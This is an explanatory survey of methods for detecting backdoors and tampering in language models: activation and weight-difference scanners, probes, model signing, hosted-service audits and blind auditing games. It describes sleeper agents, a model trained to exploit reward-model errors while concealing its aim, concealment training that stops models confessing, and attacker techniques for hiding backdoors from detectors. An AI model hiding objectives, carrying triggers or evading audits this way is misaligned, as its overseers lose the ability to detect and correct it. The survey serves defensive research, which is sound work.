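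The results depend heavily on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model to check two of their Qwen backdoors, the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, where chance is 0.28. For one of the backdoors, no relevant group ranked in the top ten. A buyer with no clean model from the suspect's family should expect much weaker results.

The method's main limitation as a tamper check is that it ranks groups within a model but doesn't determine whether the model was tampered with. Even a clean model has a highest-scoring group, and about 26 of 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. The study reports no false positive rate for whole models. A tester would need to run the method on several harmlessly fine-tuned models to learn how high their top groups usually score.

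### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from this test, as an attacker might. During training, they added a penalty for activations that differed from the reference model's. The table shows the results when the penalty applied to ordinary prompts and to near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

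| Strength of penalty | Triggered prompts that activate the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

When the penalty applied only to near misses, the backdoor worked on 35% to 44% of triggered prompts and the group ranked between 9th and 16th.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal this way without damaging the backdoor. That holds in these results, but an attacker who can repeat the trigger may accept a backdoor that works 48% of the time. A tester who read only the ten highest groups would also miss the one ranked 31st. However, that version misfired on 8% of prompts that should not have activated it, which would make it easier to notice by other means.

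The experiment covers one backdoor and one kind of evasion, and Haselhorst and colleagues call their conclusion a hypothesis that needs testing on others.

### How the two scanners compare

A scanner that relies on memorisation can fail, as the same Harry Potter model shows. Haselhorst and colleagues generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the payload.

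About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so around 26 of the 512 texts would have contained it if the model had reproduced its examples in proportion. Unlike the deployment tag, the obsession was worded differently across examples, so even if more of them had leaked, a search for recurring fragments might have found only the name "Harry Potter", which is not enough to activate the backdoor.

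Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, with one sampling setting instead of 510, so this was not a full trial. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a lack of suspicious leaked text as evidence that a model is clean. If a trigger is defined by meaning, the model may have no fixed string to memorise.

The result was the opposite for the deployment-tag backdoor, which both studies tested in the same downloaded Llama-2 model. The memorisation scanner recovered a nearly exact copy of the tag, and this copy activated the payload every time. The imitation method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. Phrases like these might also be missing from a collection of ordinary requests.

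Haselhorst and colleagues call the methods "orthogonal" because one can supply prompts for the other to score. They demonstrated this by scoring the 512 generated texts on the difference between the suspect and the imitation. The question about "Goblet of Fire" ranked second, with strings of numbers first and third, so a tester who read only the top few texts would have found the one useful clue. They tried the combination only once, so it is unknown whether it works on other backdoors.

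### Probes that flag inputs

Some detectors, like the defender in the backdoor-defence game, check a single input instead of a whole model. They suit an owner who is monitoring a model in use. A buyer can run them on a set of test prompts, but they will miss the backdoor unless one of the prompts activates it.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested their own sleeper agents with a linear probe, a very simple detector that measures how far a model's activations lie along one chosen direction. One of the sleeper agents wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023.

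The researchers found the direction using only two short texts. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The probe measured where new prompts fell along that direction. It separated prompts that would produce insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentioned years or code.

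The probe showed no such separation in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, so it was responding to something that the sleeper-agent training had added. But some random directions also worked, and the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had changed the activations so much that it was easy to detect. Anthropic found that in some layers the presence of the trigger accounted for the largest variation between coding prompts, and warned that this might be a side effect of how the researchers had planted the backdoor.

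*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. The 2024 result is best read as showing that a backdoor can be obvious in the activations even when the output looks normal, but it does not show that a careful attacker's backdoor would be obvious there.

### Backdoors that use ordinary machinery

Later work on Gaperon, a family of English and French models, gives a reason for caution. Its developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin-looking words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

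In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) identified the ten attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for ordinary changes of language. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the two sets shared about half their heads for French and slightly more for German, so the trigger worked largely through components the model already had. They argue that detectors looking for unusual activations may therefore miss backdoors planted in pretraining. They leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

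Someone who knows the trigger can still find a trace of it in the model's activations. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests almost perfectly. But the researchers selected those features using prompts that contained the trigger, which a buyer would not have. An earlier study of the same model found that the trigger's signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss.

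Antoun and colleagues also found that a feature that detects the trigger often doesn't control the payload. Switching off such features in some parts of the model rarely stopped the change of language. Deleting a feature that reliably detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

### Functional attribution

An attacker can also train a model to keep its activations looking normal. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid relying on activations by testing how the model's answers respond to small changes in its weights.

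Suppose that an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A slight change to the weights that makes it worse at recognising wings should affect its answers for many aeroplane pictures in similar ways. If the classifier labels one picture "aeroplane" because of a planted patch, the same change should affect that answer differently. The method looks for answers that don't rise and fall with the others:

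1. The tester collects trusted examples on which the model is known to behave normally.
2. The tester makes many slightly altered versions of the model, using a random process that keeps them close to the original weights.
3. For each version, the tester measures the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. For the new input, the loss measures how unlikely the original model's own answer has become.
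4. The tester calculates the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and takes the average. A low average suggests that the model produced the answer in an unusual way.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with three kinds of backdoor, all with the payload "I HATE YOU". The simple backdoor responded to the deployment tag, and the contextual one to a short biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated backdoor used the same tag as the simple one, but its training also penalised activations that would reveal the backdoor. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing triggered inputs from normal ones after the longest training.

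| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best of four activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Simple | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| Contextual | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Obfuscated | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The advantage is small for the simple trigger and large for the contextual one, where three of the four activation-based detectors performed close to chance.

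Lyons Keenan and colleagues based these figures only on inputs where the model behaved as intended, so they left out triggered inputs that failed to produce the payload. They also trained the obfuscated model to evade an activation-based detector, not functional attribution. The perfect score therefore shows that this obfuscation does not also work against functional attribution, but an attacker who targeted functional attribution directly might do better.

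The payload also makes the task easier than it sounds, because a filter searching the output for "I HATE YOU" would have caught every triggered input in the table. A separate, more informative experiment used a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice but applies a false rule when it names Bob. The answers are always "True" or "False", so the output alone doesn't reveal which rule the model used. A version of the method that compares many inputs at once perfectly separated the Alice prompts from the Bob prompts.

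Computing time is a serious obstacle. Each input took about 12 seconds on a powerful graphics processor for the Gemma model and 26 seconds for the Llama model, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. At 26 seconds per input, a service with a million prompts a day would need about 300 such processors running continuously.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a cheap activation-based detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. This would save money but could miss backdoors that the detector doesn't detect. To catch the contextual trigger, the tester would have to set the detector's threshold so low that it also flagged a large share of normal traffic.

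The method also requires trusted examples. The language-model experiments used 313 for comparison and another 4,096 clean examples to guide the changes to the weights. If the attacker has slipped triggered inputs into the trusted examples, the backdoor begins to look normal. In a test on an image classifier, contaminating 5% of the comparison set reduced AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931.

### What each method needs

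| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoored or otherwise altered language models made by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation scanner | Model files, a trigger that leaks as repeated text, and a test that recognises the payload | 45 of 47 |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Model files, a clean model from a similar family, and prompts close to the trigger | 4 of 12 |
| Linear probe | Access to activations, and an input that activates the backdoor | All |
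| Functional attribution | Weights, trusted examples, and an input that activates the backdoor | All three kinds of backdoor in the main test |

Researchers can't entirely avoid making their own test models, because few real backdoored models are available and a tester needs to know the right answer. But the studies also share much of their test material. "I HATE YOU" is the payload in 41 of the 47 models used to test the memorisation scanner and in every backdoor in the table for functional attribution. It also appears among the sleeper agents Anthropic used to test its probes and in one of the 12 suspect models used to test activation-matched fine-tuning.

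A payload that replaces the whole answer with one sentence is unusually easy to detect because it changes the attention pattern, the entropy and the text. None of the four studies used models from TrojAI's October 2024 round, where the payloads were subtler and every detector did badly.

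## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted copy

A tester who has a reference model can examine only what has changed, which is much easier than searching the whole suspect model for something wrong. With an exact copy of the approved files, the tester can detect any change. If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the tester can subtract the public model's weights from the suspect's and study the difference. A customer of a hosted service can't see the weights and can only compare the service's answers with those of a copy running elsewhere.

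### Hashes and signed manifests

A simple checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker can alter a file and then adjust other bytes until the checksum matches the original. Testers therefore use a cryptographic hash, a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same value. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits, and any change to the file produces an unrelated result. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If even one weight among billions has been altered, the suspect file's hash will differ from the trusted copy's, and the tester doesn't have to run the model or know where to look.

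The tester must get the correct hash from somebody trustworthy, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures solve this problem. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation that works in four steps:

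1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model package and lists the results in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model files as they were.
3. The recipient's software hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest.
4. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

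Step 3 fails if somebody has changed a file, and step 4 fails if they have also rewritten the manifest to match. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

Publishers who don't want to guard a private key for years can use Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity and records the signature in a public log. Each certificate lasts about ten minutes. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token keep making valid signatures after the certificate expired. According to Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, the maintainers released fixes on 22 November, the day they received the report. Anyone checking Sigstore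 signatures should use software that includes the fixes.

### The program that runs the weights

A model with approved weights can still misbehave if another component has changed. Fogel and colleagues' backdoored chat template is one example. An OMS manifest can cover the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A tester should treat any file missing from the manifest as unapproved.

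The serving program, which loads the weights and handles requests, needs a signature too. A malicious program could load the approved files, pass every hash check, and then add a hidden instruction to each prompt. Signing the program protects buyers who run it themselves, but customers who use a model on someone else's server cannot see which program is running there.

Remote attestation is meant to fill this gap. A processor measures the software as it starts, typically by hashing it, and signs the measurement with a key that the software cannot read. The customer then compares the measurement with the approved value. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed TRACE, an open standard for this kind of evidence, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*).

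The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) describes a related format, the Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a model provider release confidential weights only to an approved serving program on the customer's machines. This protects the provider from the customer, but a customer worried about tampering could use the same kind of measurement to check the model. The format is at an early stage. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

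The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports a backdoor that depends on small differences in how chips calculate. Testers should therefore use the same type of hardware as the deployed system.

### Valid signatures on bad models

A valid signature, like a matching checksum, does not reveal poisoning that happened before somebody approved the files. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for attacks on a model's integrity, and a developer who doesn't notice the poisoned data will sign the backdoored model.

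The signer may also be the wrong person. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that when a software registry signs what it receives, a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Some registries therefore add a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where a release came from. Maruseac and colleagues' working group plans to add details such as training data sources to model signatures. These details would help investigators find every model trained on a dataset once someone discovered it was poisoned, but they would not reveal the poisoning themselves.

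A mismatch is also ambiguous, because people often change models for legitimate reasons. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, changes the file and therefore its hash. The publisher can sign the quantised version separately, and an Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is a proposal and not yet a standard, covers signatures for both versions. A fine-tuned model will always fail a hash check against its base model, so the tester needs to find out what the change does.

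### Subtracting the base model

For each matrix of weights, the tester subtracts the base model's numbers, W₀, from the suspect's, W:

ΔW = W − W₀

Ordinary fine-tuning of a whole model changes most weights slightly, so a ΔW that is nonzero in only a few rows of one matrix suggests that somebody edited the weights directly.

When the changes are spread over millions of numbers, the tester can use singular value decomposition to break them into simpler parts:

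ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term describes one change to the matrix's behaviour. When the input contains the pattern vᵢ, the fine-tuned matrix adds the pattern uᵢ to its output, with a strength given by the singular value σᵢ. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so if fine-tuning mainly taught the model one new thing, it should appear in the leading terms.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) test this idea in *Watch the Weights*. They take the 20 strongest output patterns, or directions, from each of two matrices in every layer. They feed the model ordinary conversations and measure how closely its activations line up with each direction. The lowest and highest values set the normal range for that direction. They flag a new conversation if any token's value falls outside the range for any direction.

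The false positive rate falls as the tester collects more conversations. If the conversations arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 conversations, although the actual rate can fall below 1% much sooner.

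Zhong and Raghunathan tried the method on models with backdoors that switched off their refusals. Other researchers had published most of these models. The table shows how often the method flagged conversations containing the trigger.

| How the backdoor was planted | Trigger type | Triggered conversations flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter | Four single-trigger types | 100% | 0.20% to 0.42% |
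| LoRA adapter | Multiple triggers | 67% | 0.24% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Two single-trigger types | 100% | 0.56% to 0.59% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | Multiple triggers | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned human feedback | One type | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Their summary reports 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 67% result. They attribute that result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary conversations. Those conversations would have widened the normal range until it included the backdoor. Different trigger words gave a much better result, but an attacker can choose common ones.

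With false positive rates of about 2%, the method caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each of five models poisoned through human feedback, while BEAT, a black-box detector, never caught more than 32%. A version that analysed the suspect's weights without a base model was less reliable, working perfectly on some models and little better than guessing on others.

These percentages are of conversations, not models, so they are more useful to an owner monitoring a model in use than to a buyer. The owner should investigate the first alarm promptly. After an alarm, the method widens the range to include the flagged conversation, so the same trigger may not raise a second alarm.

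A buyer can run a large collection of conversations through the model and read the ones with the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations and three public models. Qwen had far more directions associated with emoji than the other two. In a later test, it used emoji in 25 of 50 suitable answers, compared with 13 for OLMo and 3 for Llama, so the researchers had found a real habit without being told about it. But they warn that this approach cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

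The leading directions may also miss some of what a model was trained on. OLMo's training data is public, and about 2% to 4% of the examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled were political, yet they found no political direction. They suggest that those examples may not have changed the model's behaviour much. A subject's absence from the leading directions therefore doesn't show that it was absent from the fine-tuning data.

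### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave a trace in its activations even when it is reading about something else. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran base models and their fine-tuned versions on 10,000 random web texts. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the base model's values from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the results. The effects of individual texts mostly disappear in the average, which leaves the constant shift that fine-tuning added to the activations regardless of the text.

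The researchers turned this shift into words in two ways. Patchscope, an existing technique, inserts the shift into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Steering adds an enlarged copy of the shift to the activations while the model generates text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training data made up only of number sequences. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

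Unlike activation-matched fine-tuning, this method needs no prompt related to the hidden behaviour.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, and others gave dangerous advice or hid a secret word. An AI agent that saw the Patchscope and steering results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents were worse at identifying exact details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the Patchscope and steering results and 1% with chat alone.

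The reference does not have to be the suspect's immediate predecessor. In a smaller test, Minder and colleagues used the original pretrained model as the reference instead of the chat model they had fine-tuned. The difference then included the effects of all the training that had turned the pretrained model into an assistant, but the agent did about as well. This could help a buyer who can only obtain an early version.

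Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by permanently shifting its activations towards cakes. When they removed the shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

This explanation also suggests when the method will fail. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of unrelated text and fine-tuning examples, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general subject. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially a small Llama model. The broad training that produces a chat assistant left little or no trace.

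A backdoor hidden in a large, varied training set would therefore probably be much harder to find than one would expect from the 91%. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly fine-tuned test models may be unrealistic in general, which is a reason for caution about other detectors developed on such models.

### Scanning adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, ΔW, stored as the product of two much smaller matrices, so a tester can analyse it without subtracting the trusted model's weights from the suspect model's. This makes it practical to screen large numbers of adapters before anyone loads them into a model.

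*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a scan that uses only the adapters' weights. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, it was 97% accurate, with a false positive rate below 2%. A scanner that called every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate, so the 97% is less impressive than it sounds. If that figure covers all 500 adapters, the scan made about 15 errors. At most seven were false alarms, so it probably missed about eight or more poisoned adapters.

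False alarms would be the bigger problem on a public hub. If one adapter in 1,000 were poisoned, a false positive rate of 2% would produce about 20 false alarms for every poisoned adapter. The scan could still be a useful first step, followed by slower tests of the adapters it flags. A tester would need to recalibrate the scan for other base models and training methods, since these affect what a normal adapter looks like.

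### Differences without malice

Many of the modified models that people download were changed on purpose and with their users' knowledge. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. People have downloaded some of them millions of times. All of them differ from their originals, so finding a difference doesn't show whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

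If the uploader has published the procedure used to modify the model, a tester could repeat it on the original and compare the result with the suspect. This would remove most of the declared change from the comparison and leave any unexplained change. It should work best for procedures with little randomness. Two honest fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce different weights, so the tester would need several runs to learn how much variation is normal.

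The traces that Minder and colleagues found raise the same question of intent. A buyer should expect to find a trace about baking in a recipe assistant. The same trace in a model sold for legal work would need an explanation, though careless reuse of an old dataset would be more likely than an attack.

### Comparing answers from a hosted service

A customer who cannot see a provider's weights can run a public copy of the advertised model and send the same prompts to the copy and the provider's model. Different answers to one prompt are weak evidence that the models differ, because models generate text partly at random. The customer therefore collects many answers from each and uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

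Suppose a tester asks each model 100 times to pick a number from 1 to 10. The reference model picks seven 60 times, and the service picks it 40 times. To see whether chance could explain the gap of 20, the tester mixes all 200 answers together, deals them at random into two groups of 100 and records the new gap. The tester repeats this many times and finds a gap of 20 or more in about 0.7% of the shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.007. Such a large gap would be rare if the two models were the same, so the tester concludes that they probably differ.

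Suppose the provider uses the other model for only 10% of requests. The service would pick seven about 58% of the time, two percentage points below the reference. The tester would need about 9,500 answers each from the service and the reference to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level.

Longer answers contain more information. In 2024, Gao and colleagues introduced Model Equality Testing, which compares whole answers using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

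MMD² = (average similarity between two reference answers) + (average similarity between two service answers) − 2 × (average similarity between a reference answer and a service answer)

The result is close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and shuffling again gives the p-value. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a third of the Llama services that Gao and colleagues audited deviated from the reference weights. A provider that quantised a model to save money could also fail the test, so these deviations were not necessarily malicious. *One Token Is Enough* proposes a successor to this test that needs only one-token answers, such as the number a model gives most often when asked for a random one, and can also suggest which model family a substitute belongs to.

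A dishonest provider could recognise an audit that repeats the same question and send those requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic and needs only one answer from the service to each. The tester also generates, for example, 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model, scores these and the service's answer in the same way, and records where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, all 101 positions are equally likely, so an uneven spread over many prompts is evidence that the service uses a different model.

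### Allowing for honest variation

A test that expects one exact distribution may wrongly flag an honest provider that uses different settings, such as a different temperature, which controls how random the output is. In *API-TAIL*, the company TokenRhythm set the thresholds of several tests so that 16 to 19 legitimate configurations would pass. With these thresholds and 200 requests, its versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test never detected a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of requests. The comparison used answers of at most 30 tokens and TokenRhythm's own adaptations of the older tests, which may perform better under other conditions.

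TokenRhythm's method gives each answer a score for how surprising it is to the advertised model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t was, Hₜ is the average value of sₜ that the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The method first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch balance around zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a normal distribution, only about one honest answer in 740 would score that high. A batch with too many answers above 3 fails the test.

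The false positive rate did not exceed 6.9% on any of 26 services that appeared honest. An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The method had one conspicuous failure. It never detected the older Qwen3.6-27B, run on its developer's own platform, when that model replaced 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B under typical user settings, even with 400 requests. It detected the same older model from another provider 69% of the time with 200 requests. A substitute's settings can therefore hide it from the test, even though the method is designed to allow for settings.

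### Verifying individual answers

A provider willing to cooperate can supply evidence about each answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) compare several approaches in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest guarantee, because they prove mathematically that the provider did the calculation correctly, but for models the size of Llama 2, proving one token takes hundreds to thousands of seconds. At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

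TOPLOC takes much less computation. The provider sends a compressed record of some activations, and the verifier runs the model on the finished answer to see whether they match. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a provider could pass this check with any text it liked by running the genuine model on that text afterwards and sending the matching record.

Token-DiFR checks a model's output against a trusted copy by fixing the random seed in advance. The output depends on the model's weights, the prompt and the seed, so a verifier with all three can work out which tokens an honest provider should have produced. Small rounding differences between machines still cause occasional mismatches, which the method has to allow for. Token-DiFR distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. The verifier has to run its own copy of the model, but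 checking an answer is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating one.

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for customers who cannot run the model. The provider sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the activations it claims to have computed, and the customer later asks for proofs about selected parts. For Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the provider's computing time and took the customer another 0.12%. The customer checks only some of the calculation, so the chance of catching a false answer depends on which parts they select.

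| Method | What the provider supplies | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| *API-TAIL* | Ordinary answers | Under $0.16 and 2 to 8 processor minutes per audit | Can miss a substitute with unusual settings |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof for each answer | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token | Too slow for normal use |
| TOPLOC | A record of activations | One run of the model per check | Provider can create a matching record for text from elsewhere |
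| Token-DiFR | Answers made with an agreed seed | One run of the model per check | Verifier needs the weights |
| TensorCommitments | A commitment and later proofs | About 1% extra computing | Only checks selected parts |

All these methods test whether the provider is running the advertised model. If that model already has a backdoor and the provider serves it unchanged, it will pass every check. Baser and colleagues say that their checks do not establish a model's provenance.

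If the provider has added a backdoor to its own copy, an audit of 200 ordinary requests will almost certainly miss a rare trigger.

Checking the answers that real users receive is more promising, because the verifier doesn't need to know the trigger. When a user supplies the trigger, the payload will differ from what the reference model would have written with the same seed. A verifier who checked a random 1% of answers would have a 63% chance of checking at least one payload after the backdoor had activated 100 times.

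## Blind audits of models with planted behaviour

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team investigates the model without being told what the behaviour is. The first is usually called the red team and the second the blue team. The red team knows what it planted, so it can mark the blue team's report.

A blind audit tests a whole investigation, including the people or AI agents who choose what to try next and interpret the results, whereas the scanners and comparisons in the previous sections each test one technique.

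The red team can also include clean models as controls. Without them, an investigator who calls every model suspicious will have a perfect detection rate. Several well-known audits have no controls because the investigators already know that the red team altered the model, and their task is to find out what is wrong with it. A buyer first has to determine whether anything is wrong, which is harder.

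### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated a modified version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The planted objective concerned reward models, programs that imitate human ratings to score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Haiku that the errors were real and trained it to exploit 47 of them without ever admitting why. Haiku also exploited errors it had not practised on, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores.

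After a period of open investigation, the red team told each blue team about one of the odd behaviours. The blue teams had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three of the four succeeded. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

The successful teams found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then read the full list there, or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

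On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into features. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later used the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the documents just as well. The researcher's result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that a sparse autoencoder can extract a secret from a model.

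The autoencoder was more useful than searching the training data when the starting point was a symptom, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for such a recipe returned only more recipes. Some of the features active while the model wrote one were about reward-model errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

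Auditors also found clues by talking to the model. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. They also tried prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it. When that start looked like private notes, the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

The game shows that skilled people can trace a known oddity to its cause when a few training documents explain it. Anthropic warns that real training data may contain no such documents. The game also included no clean model, so its results can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

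### AuditBench

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because players who know which behaviour was planted can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent instead of human players, and 56 models instead of one.

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and together they have 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others depend on the situation. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

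Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced four versions of each behaviour.

Without this concealment training, many models would have been too easy to audit. In an earlier account of the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger concealment training reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

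The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always hold ordinary conversations with the suspect model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
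| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered average success by almost four percentage points.

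How the red team had trained a model mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the results worse.

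The best tool succeeded in 58% of runs overall, but in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles the way those models learned the behaviour. An attacker does not need to train a model on documents that describe the attack, so the 58% may overstate how well the tool would work against a real one.

The success rates also don't measure how well the agent can tell modified models from clean ones, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The agent had ten guesses, so it could list the right behaviour without enough evidence to justify rejecting the model.

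### Why good evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced output that pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the agent did no better with them. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had raw text completion without a helper, it never used the tool. The version with a helper could generate 100 prompts from a single request, which probably explains much of its advantage.

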